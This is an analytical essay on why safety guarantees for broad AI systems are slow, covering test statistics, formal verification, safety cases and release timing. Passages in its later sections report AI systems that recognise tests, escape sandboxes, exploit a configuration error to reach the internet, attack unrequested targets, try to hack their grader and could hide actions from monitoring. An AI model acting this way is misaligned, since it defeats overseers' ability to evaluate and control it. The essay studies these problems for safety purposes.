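Long tasks also slow testing because somebody has to design each one and work out how to score it. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only five of METR's 228 tasks run to 16 hours or longer. If a model completed all five, testers could say with 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than 45% of tasks like them. To lower that figure to 5%, the model would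 have to complete 59 such tasks without a failure. Running it many times on the same five would measure its reliability on those tasks, but wouldn't show much about how it would handle a customer's next long task.

METR's tasks measure ability, and ability tests have a further problem called saturation. Once models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, it cannot distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, and researchers have to write harder questions. A safety guarantee, by contrast, requires a test that the system passes every time, but even a perfect score can be less reassuring than it looks. A system that answers 500 questions without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about one in 170, which would be poor for an assistant that handles thousands of payments a day.

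All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which some recent models have given testers reason to doubt. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Suppose that a model recognises nine tests in ten and is more careful in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials would then show its ordinary behaviour, and they would support a bound of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials could support a bound on its ordinary behaviour.

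Recognising a test probably depends more on capability than on breadth, but a narrow program can rarely do it. A chess engine has no information about who is playing or why. A model trained on much of the internet has descriptions of AI evaluations in its training data, and an artificial-looking request may be enough for it to recognise a test. Testers can make their requests look more realistic, for instance by copying them from real use, but that is easiest for the kinds of use that already exist.

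### Ways to shorten the testing

The most obvious reply to large trial counts is that computers can run the trials. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, asks why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Software is even easier to copy. If each trial takes a minute, 600,000 trials would take one copy of an assistant more than a year, but 1,000 copies could finish them in ten hours.

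Someone also has to decide whether each answer in the trials was right. If a person needed five minutes per answer, checking 600,000 answers would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Butler and Finelli thought testing could succeed for systems that receive inputs rarely and can run through them fast. On their figures, a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.32 years of testing to reach the aviation standard. But they added that such systems usually take longer over each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Both points apply to an assistant that each customer consults once a day.

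Testers can have a second model grade the answers, but it may fail on the same cases as the model being tested. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams write for the same job so that one can catch the other's mistakes. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so the other is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Similarly, an AI grader may miss exactly the hard cases that the assistant got wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible, but argue that the limit is now how far testers can trust the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. A grader that overlooks one failure in ten has a modest effect on the numbers, but one that always overlooks a particular kind of failure can make the result worthless for that kind.

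Developers can also get more information from each trial. A pass-or-fail test counts two safe answers the same, even if one had a 1% chance of being harmful and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for each test query and then look at the highest values. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries leads to a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 100,000. Extreme value statistics, which insurers use for floods, can extend this trend to estimate the risk from the riskiest of a million untested queries. A developer can then forecast how risk will grow as more people use the model.

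The forecast depends on test queries that resemble future ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that past use will be representative for many risks, and suggests small beta tests to collect suitable queries. It lists checks on the curve's fit and estimates of uncertainty as possible improvements. Because the method relies on past use, it suits the bank's pooled claim about its usual mix of requests. It helps less with new kinds of use, which a broad system keeps acquiring. The alternative is to search deliberately for queries that cause harm, but this can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice and miss serious ones by looking in the wrong place.

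Evidence from one kind of task can also apply to another. The figure of 600,000 trials treats the twenty kinds of task as unrelated. If all of them depended on the same skills and failed at the same rate, 30,000 trials would be enough for all of them. Real systems are presumably somewhere in between, and correlations between benchmarks give a rough idea of where. What developers know before testing begins can also count as evidence. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers it unrealistic to judge a car by its mileage alone, since nobody would build one without abundant precautions. This contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

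It is hard to establish how much confidence a developer's good record justifies. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last n products all met their reliability targets. If an assessor starts with no opinion of the developer's methods, the probability that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product will miss its target, even assuming it resembles the old ones. They conclude that combining a good record with a long clean test supports a stronger claim than either alone, but not a dramatically stronger one.

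Generality in its other sense, the steepness of the success curve, could save some of the testing time that breadth adds. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry five, so engineers can test it under a heavy load and skip the light ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software normally has no equivalent of load, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. For a system with a very steep curve, difficulty would serve as the load. Trials without failures just below the point where success collapses would count as evidence about easier tasks of every kind. But the curve would have to be steep for every kind of task, and testers could not assume that from a high overall score. If the system did poorly on one kind, hard questions about the others would not reveal it.

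## Proofs and safety cases for broad systems

Tests can show only that failure is rare, however many trials a system passes. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including requests that no tester thought of. If broad systems take longer to test because nobody can list their uses, a proof could avoid that problem. But proofs have their own difficulties, most of which also increase with breadth.

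### What a proof of safety needs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a proof would involve. It starts from the view that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. The paper notes that evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

They propose combining three components. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is correct. When a full proof is not feasible, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

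ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions, is a narrow system that shows how the components fit together. Researchers have trained 45 small neural networks to issue its advice. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and picks one of five pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn or no turn.

| Component | Collision-avoidance controller | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
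| Specification | Never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | Never give harmful advice |
| World model | How two aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond | The user's circumstances, other people, medicine, law, markets |
| Verifier | Must cover five numbers in and five possible outputs | Must cover any text in, and any text or software action out |

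A verifier can check the controller's rule without a world model because the rule concerns only inputs and outputs, but it would need a world model to prove that the two aircraft will not collide.

Writing specifications is routine for controllers of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a ban on harmful advice is hard to specify for a chatbot. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Banning advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

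The work grows as the bank's assistant from the earlier examples takes on more tasks. The rule "no payment without the account holder's approval" can be written in a line or two of logic, and the world model can be little more than the bank's records. If the assistant also answers mortgage questions, the bank needs a definition of misleading advice and a model of interest rates, household budgets and how customers act on advice, none of which it can take from its work on payments.

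Some proofs avoid the problem by covering a simpler program that limits what the assistant can do, rather than the assistant itself. The bank could send every payment through a short conventional program that moves money only after the customer confirms. If the assistant has no other way to make a payment, a proof about that program holds however many other skills the assistant has. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, since their guarantee covers an AI together with the software and hardware around it. The effort needed for a proof then depends much more on how many harms the bank wants to rule out than on how many things the assistant can do. But a program like this can't stop bad mortgage advice, because giving advice is what the assistant is for.

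### What verifiers can handle

Progress on verifiers is the easiest to measure, because researchers hold a competition every year. A typical problem is to determine whether any input in a given range can make a neural network produce a forbidden output. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for such networks, so no known method can solve every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

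*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems that shows why verifying networks is hard. Each starts with a logic puzzle in which every variable in a list must be made true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. The designer then builds a network with one input per variable. When every input is 0 or 1, the network's first output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. The second output rises above zero if any input is not 0 or 1. So the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast method for every puzzle of this type, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for half a century without finding one.

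That result is about the worst case, and many real cases are easier. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 of these problems, which had between 2 and 100 variables.

The leading tools work by bounding a network's output and splitting its input range. For example, we might want to prove that a tiny network computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, never outputs more than 1.5. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so a crude bound on the output is 2, which is too high. The tool then splits the range of x and bounds the output on each part.

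| Range of x | Largest first term | Smallest second term | Bound on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

No bound is above 1.5, so the proof is complete. However, the number of pieces can double with each input that is halved. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, and halving each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture gives a number of pieces with 925 digits. Real tools use tighter bounds and more careful splits, but they still run out of time on some problems.

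The table below shows how the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, did on five sets of problems. A problem counts as solved if the tool found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying queries to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
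| Recognising small pictures (transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Recognising small pictures (convolutional network) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Recognising larger pictures | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The proofs in the table cover very different things, so the last row is weak evidence that size hardly matters. A collision-avoidance proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in a whole region of possible encounters. A proof about pictures covers only one picture and slight changes to its pixels, so each new picture needs its own proof. This is closer to a test with a margin around it than to a guarantee about pictures in general. Using such proofs for a system that accepts almost any input would bring back the problem that there is no list of its uses.

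Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are still hard to verify even when very small. The two in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times as large. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the problem set's designers had removed pictures with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly claimed proofs, and the result needs confirmation.

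The queries to chatbots are the closest the competition comes to everyday language. Some are medical, and others ask whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks only the small network that classifies these lists, so the proof doesn't cover the language model. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 problems. Each counterexample is a list of numbers that the small network classifies wrongly, and it may not correspond to any sentence a person would write.

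Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this seems to reduce their accuracy. In one set of networks, those trained to withstand very slight changes to a picture classified about 84% of pictures correctly. Comparable networks trained to withstand changes four times as large classified only 57% correctly.

Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, though in the longer term they hope to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network very close to a limit may behave differently from the one in the proof.

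### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that better verifiers would not solve the main problem, which is that proofs are about symbols while the harms that worry people happen in the physical and social world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

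Threats that involve people are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a human body would require simulating the body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, a developer would not even know whose minds to model, because a chatbot's reply could end up in a private email or a political speech. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot also can't easily check that it describes the chatbot they are using.

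A reader's reply that appears with Dickson's essay argues that he attacks a stronger proposal than the one his opponents made, because proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. This is a fair correction, but the proof is feasible because it covers only the sequences on a list, not all harmful DNA. A developer who wants to rule out harm in general still needs to simulate the body.

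Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a world model has an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the chance that it makes no errors is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Keeping that chance at 99.9% over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in a million. Establishing this rate purely by observation, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million observations without an error. The testing burden therefore moves from the AI system to the world model. This could still save work, because developers could reuse a well-tested model for each new version of the system, but a broad system would need a model for each area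 it works in.

They suggest treating human behaviour differently because it is too complex to predict. The model would list what a person might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and the proof would have to hold for every action listed. This suits a payment program, which can be safe whatever the customer types, but an adviser that had to be safe whatever people did with its advice could say very little.

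Their remaining replies are less persuasive. They argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a harmful plan needs only one route that works and can avoid the parts of the world that are hard to predict, while a proof of safety has to rule out every route to harm. They also point out that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make a strong guarantee more likely.

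Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that attempts to specify correct behaviour face limits that are fundamental, not just practical. The competition results are consistent with Hatfield-Dodds's milder criticism. Two tools solved all 80 problems in a set about a controller for a small drone. But the designers had replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network that approximates it, so the proofs are about the approximation.

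### How a safety case fits together

When developers can't prove that a system is safe, they can still make a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

A safety case has three kinds of part. Claims state what is supposed to be true, evidence supports the most specific claims, and arguments explain why those claims together establish the general one. The bank might claim that its assistant will make no unauthorised payments. It could divide this into three smaller claims:

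- Every payment goes through the confirmation program. The evidence is a review of the assistant's access rights.
- The program never moves money without a confirmation. The evidence is a proof.
- Customers understand what they are confirming. The evidence is a study in which people use the app.

The bank also has to explain why its argument leaves nothing out. A reviewer might ask what happens if a thief has the customer's phone, and the bank would then need a fourth claim. Such gaps are easier to find when the reasoning is written down.

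A broader system needs a longer safety case, and the more claims a case depends on, the more confidence each one requires. Suppose each of the assistant's twenty kinds of task needs three claims of its own, and the overall conclusion fails if any one of the 60 is false. If the bank is 99% confident in each claim, its confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 40%, or about 55% if the doubts are independent. To be sure of reaching 95% overall, it would need about 99.92% confidence in every claim. A safeguard that protects many tasks at once is therefore valuable, because one well-supported claim can replace a dozen weaker ones.

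### The inability argument and its successors

The simplest safety case is that a system lacks the skill to cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument and distinguishes it from three others: that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system attempted it, that the system would not attempt it although it could, and that credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

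For a narrow system, an inability argument takes almost no work. The collision-avoidance network can only pick one of five pieces of advice, so it cannot write a phishing email and nobody has to test whether it can. A broad model has no such obvious limits, so its developers have to test for each dangerous skill separately. They also have to show that when the model fails a test, it lacks the skill and wasn't just held back by a badly worded request or a missing tool.

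Steepness, the other sense of generality, can strengthen an inability argument. For a system with a steep success curve, a dangerous task well above its limit is practically impossible, while a system with a shallower curve will sometimes succeed. System C from the earlier comparison solves one in ten tasks between difficulty 5 and 10. If a harmful task lies in that range and a criminal can make 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. A low success rate is therefore not enough to support an inability argument when it is easy to try again after failing.

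The argument stops holding for one skill at a time, and it can stop holding before anyone has demonstrated the skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) defines levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the High level, and at the Critical level it must also have safeguards in place during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was requiring its strictest security safeguards for work on Astra, which it had not yet released, because it had determined that Astra models *may* have a critical level of cyber capability.

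OpenAI then had to gather other kinds of evidence. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company says it is holding back its largest planned run to validate safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". Evidence of alignment concerns how the system is disposed to behave, rather than whether the safeguards work. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies safety cases to training as well as release.

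An argument from safeguards needs more evidence because the safeguards have to work against people who are trying to defeat them. Layering safeguards can reduce the testing required. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Testers could establish each filter's rate separately with about 600 trials in total and no misses, instead of the 30,000 needed to test the combined rate directly. But they would also need evidence that the misses are independent, because some safeguards, such as an assistant and its AI grader, might miss the same requests.

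Evidence about dispositions is harder to obtain, because a system that intends harm and one that doesn't may behave identically when observed. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system that recognises a test could act to subvert it, and Claude 4.6 often seemed to recognise tests. The inability argument has a natural stopping point, when the system has failed every serious attempt to make it do the task, but there is no agreed equivalent for showing that a capable system will choose not to do it.

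### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

All this work could become easier if AI did it, and the proving is already getting easier. OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 included many machine-checked proofs. The verification competition offers evidence more closely related to safety. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It solved 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no incorrect results. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, solved 1,378, although it attempted about half as many kinds of problem and ran without a graphics processor.

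AI can also help replace a network with something easier to verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes what the speaker calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted what the network had learned as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds all numbers correctly.

In both cases, the property to prove was already settled. Each competition problem comes with a precise statement of it, and everyone agrees on what correct addition is. Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proving, but he sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling and specification, where he thinks the greatest difficulties lie.

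AI can draft specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write parts of the world model as programs, and that AI could assemble specifications from pieces that people have checked. Checking a specification is harder to automate. A computer can confirm that a proof follows from a specification, but it has no comparable procedure for confirming that the specification captures what people want. The bank's payment program could satisfy its specification while a fraudster talks a customer into pressing "confirm". A second AI could help by searching for such gaps, but people would still have to decide which of its findings count as harm and whether the bank should prevent them.

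Some invented but plausible figures show how much faster proofs would help with a broad system. Suppose the bank needs one rule for each of its twenty kinds of task and one for each of the 190 pairs, and each rule takes nine working days to prove and one day for people to check. The 210 rules would take 2,100 days. If AI cut each proof to an hour, the total would fall to about 236 days, nearly all of it human checking. With forty kinds of task, there would be 820 rules and more than 900 days of work. The guarantee would arrive about nine times sooner in either case, but doubling the assistant's breadth would still roughly quadruple the wait.

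## When a slow guarantee means more risk

A slow guarantee adds risk only if people use the system before the guarantee is ready. Burden and Hernández-Orallo do not discuss whether people would do so. That depends partly on how quickly developers release new models, since a guarantee for one model may not apply to the next.

### Release dates and guarantee times

Suppose a developer replaces its model every *T* days. Testers start on a safety guarantee the day each model comes out, and they need *G* days to finish. Each model then spends its first *G* days in use without a guarantee, or its whole life if its successor arrives sooner. The share of time without a guarantee is

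*G* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

Anthropic released models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, an average of 35 days apart. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a newsletter article critical of the company, dates the next release to 9 November, which raises the average to about 38 days. The guarantee times in the table are hypothetical.

| Time to finish a guarantee | Releases to 22 September (every 35 days) | Releases to 9 November (every 38.25 days) | Fable models only (every 76.5 days) |
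|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 28 days | 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 56 days | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 70 days | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The last column is there because Anthropic sells several model lines, and a new Opus doesn't replace the current Fable. For a customer who uses only Fable, the interval is about twice as long.

Breadth affects exposure through *G*. Doubling the number of kinds of task turns a 14-day job into a 28-day one, which leaves a 35-day model uncovered for 80% of its life. If most of the work lies in checking pairs, the job takes about 56 days and the model never has a guarantee. Once the job takes as long as the model's life, further delay doesn't change the uncovered share, so a guarantee that takes ten years leaves a 35-day model no more exposed than one that takes 70 days. The argument that slower guarantees mean more risk therefore works best for systems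 that testers can still almost keep up with.

Using a model without a guarantee leads to harm only if the model has a dangerous fault. Suppose that one model in ten has such a fault, and that a faulty model causes one serious incident per 100 days of use. Suppose also that the work on the guarantee would reveal the fault and the developer would then withdraw the model. Without guarantees, there would be an incident about every 2.7 years. If each model had a 35-day life and the guarantee arrived after 14 days, there would be one about every seven years. If no model had the fault, the share of time without a guarantee would be the same, but nobody would be harmed.

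The model's assumption that testers start on release day is too pessimistic. If they start ten days earlier, a guarantee that takes 14 days leaves only four days uncovered. The assumption that they start from nothing each time may also be too pessimistic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, which relies on progress being roughly continuous, with no large jump in ability from a modest increase in computing power and research effort. If progress is continuous in this way, some of the evidence about one AI model should carry over to the next, and a small update might need only a few days of new work.

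Other evidence takes far longer than 70 days. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, which it describes as a generation behind the frontier. It rates loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. A review of published studies is slower than a developer's own tests, so this delay is a poor measure of *G*. More seriously, the paper warns that researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly. If so, a guarantee that needed those tests would never be finished.

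A developer that waits for its guarantees releases its models later. Suppose the guarantee time is 70 days and the developer builds a new model every 35. If it keeps building while testers work, customers get each model 70 days late, and testers have two models to examine at any time. If it stops building until they finish, a new model comes out every 105 days, or about three and a half times a year instead of ten. Delay can also add risk, because people go on using an older model whose faults the new one may have fixed.

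### Withheld models and paused training

Some developers delayed models in 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later estimated that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

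Withholding a model protects customers, but the developer's own staff and software may still be using it. Business Today's *Stop training new models* (2026) relays an Axios report that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. Axios also linked unreleased models to major incidents, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in that attack a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking part in a test went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. So for systems that can act, the time without a guarantee starts when the developer first runs them with any route to the outside world, which may be months before release.

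Pausing training deals with more of this exposure. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company hadn't known about, and it fixed them. Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after it stopped.

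OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. The day before, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training on its own judgement about three weeks before their report was published.

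Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, putting off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

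*Same Song, New Ticker* contains the sharpest criticism of this delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Its stock market prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors, and the company still released two models on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

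Outside evaluators might resolve the complaint about secrecy. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them the kind of access that employees have, and they could check a start date if they were free to publish their findings. But they could not settle whether the company's standard is high enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate for what the company is trying to build. If he is right, a developer could keep every promise to wait and still release a dangerous model.

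Anthropic's other new rule is closer to the release-interval model. For 14 days after training a frontier model, the company will not use it for research that makes later models more capable, though safety work is allowed. That is enough time to examine the model before using it to build the next one only if the examination takes 14 days or less. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's releases, so at the 2026 pace the company would often release a newer model before it could use the previous one for such research.

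### Who can afford to wait

A developer that waits alone falls behind its rivals. If it promises to wait only on the condition that everyone else does, a single refusal releases it. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, and argues for slowing down under common rules. He defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to make each model safe and giving outside evaluators time to confirm that it is. This amounts to lengthening *T* until it exceeds *G*.

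According to WPXI, METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If the extra speed went into more frequent releases, with one every 19 days instead of 38, a guarantee that takes 14 days to produce would leave models uncovered 74% of the time. If it went into bigger improvements at the same intervals, less of the evidence from earlier models would apply to each new one, so the guarantee would take longer.

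A law can require a safety evaluation but let developers release a model before the evaluation is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. For example, if the deadline were 30 days and the evaluation took 70, customers could have the model for 40 days before the result came in. Broad models take longer to evaluate, so they would be the most likely to go on sale before their evaluations were finished.

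### Whether high-stakes uses wait anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important uses of AI do wait for evidence of safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, because organisations and regulators demand this evidence first. In the United States, those regulators include the Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test for every situation they may encounter, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a major reason for the slow adoption. They also say that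 self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly the cars could gain road experience at each stage.

If they are right, the main harm from a slow guarantee in high-stakes work is delay. But one of their own examples is less reassuring. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in Epic's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. The tool was narrow and the hospitals had evidence that it worked, but that evidence was wrong, and patients were exposed to the tool's errors until someone found out.

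Shah and colleagues are less confident that guarantees will arrive in time. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. They write that some approaches to safety could provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but that it is "unclear that they will be ready in time". They therefore favour measures that developers could quickly apply to existing methods, such as monitoring, limits on access and training that discourages harmful behaviour. They still intend to support these measures with safety cases, which would provide some evidence of safety, though weaker than a strong guarantee.

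The two positions are partly about different products. A regulator can make a hospital wait for a sepsis tool because the tool has one declared purpose. A general assistant has no such purpose, and a doctor can ask it to diagnose a patient as soon as the assistant is released. Nobody has approved that use, and regulators may not even know about it. Breadth therefore increases risk both by slowing guarantees and by letting people bypass the institutions that would have made them wait. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mostly from single-purpose applications, where both problems are less severe.

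They also attribute the risks of AI mainly to its deployment rather than its development. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against this. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with its agents, according to The Straits Times, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test. A hospital's caution protects its patients, but not a company whose servers an agent breaks into during an evaluation.

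### Safety taxes

How long developers will wait for a safety guarantee depends on how much effort safety takes. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the effort that goes into making a technology safe relative to the effort that goes into making it capable. If 100 people work on making a model more capable and 10 work on making it safe, the tax is 10%. A safety-tax function gives the tax needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability.

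How the safety tax changes over time depends on the problem. The bank pays once for its program for confirming payments and can reuse it for every later assistant, so the program's share of total spending shrinks as spending on capability grows. Protecting against scams is a continuing cost, because each new skill gives fraudsters something else to exploit. Most problems probably combine the two, with a tax that rises to a peak while researchers look for a solution and then settles at a lower level. Whether developers will wait depends mostly on the peak. A company that gives up 10% of its budget without complaint may refuse to give up half, even for a year.

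Breadth can raise the safety tax at every level. Suppose each kind of task takes 100 units of work to develop and 5 to check, and each pair of kinds takes 1 unit to check.

| Kinds of task | Development | Safety work | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 290 | 14.5% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 980 | 24.5% |
| 40, if the extra skills come free | 2,000 | 980 | 49% |

The last row is probably closest to how language models develop, since one round of training can improve many skills at once, including some the developer wasn't aiming for. The developer does less work to build the new skills but still has to check them. A stricter guarantee takes more trials, which raises the tax further.

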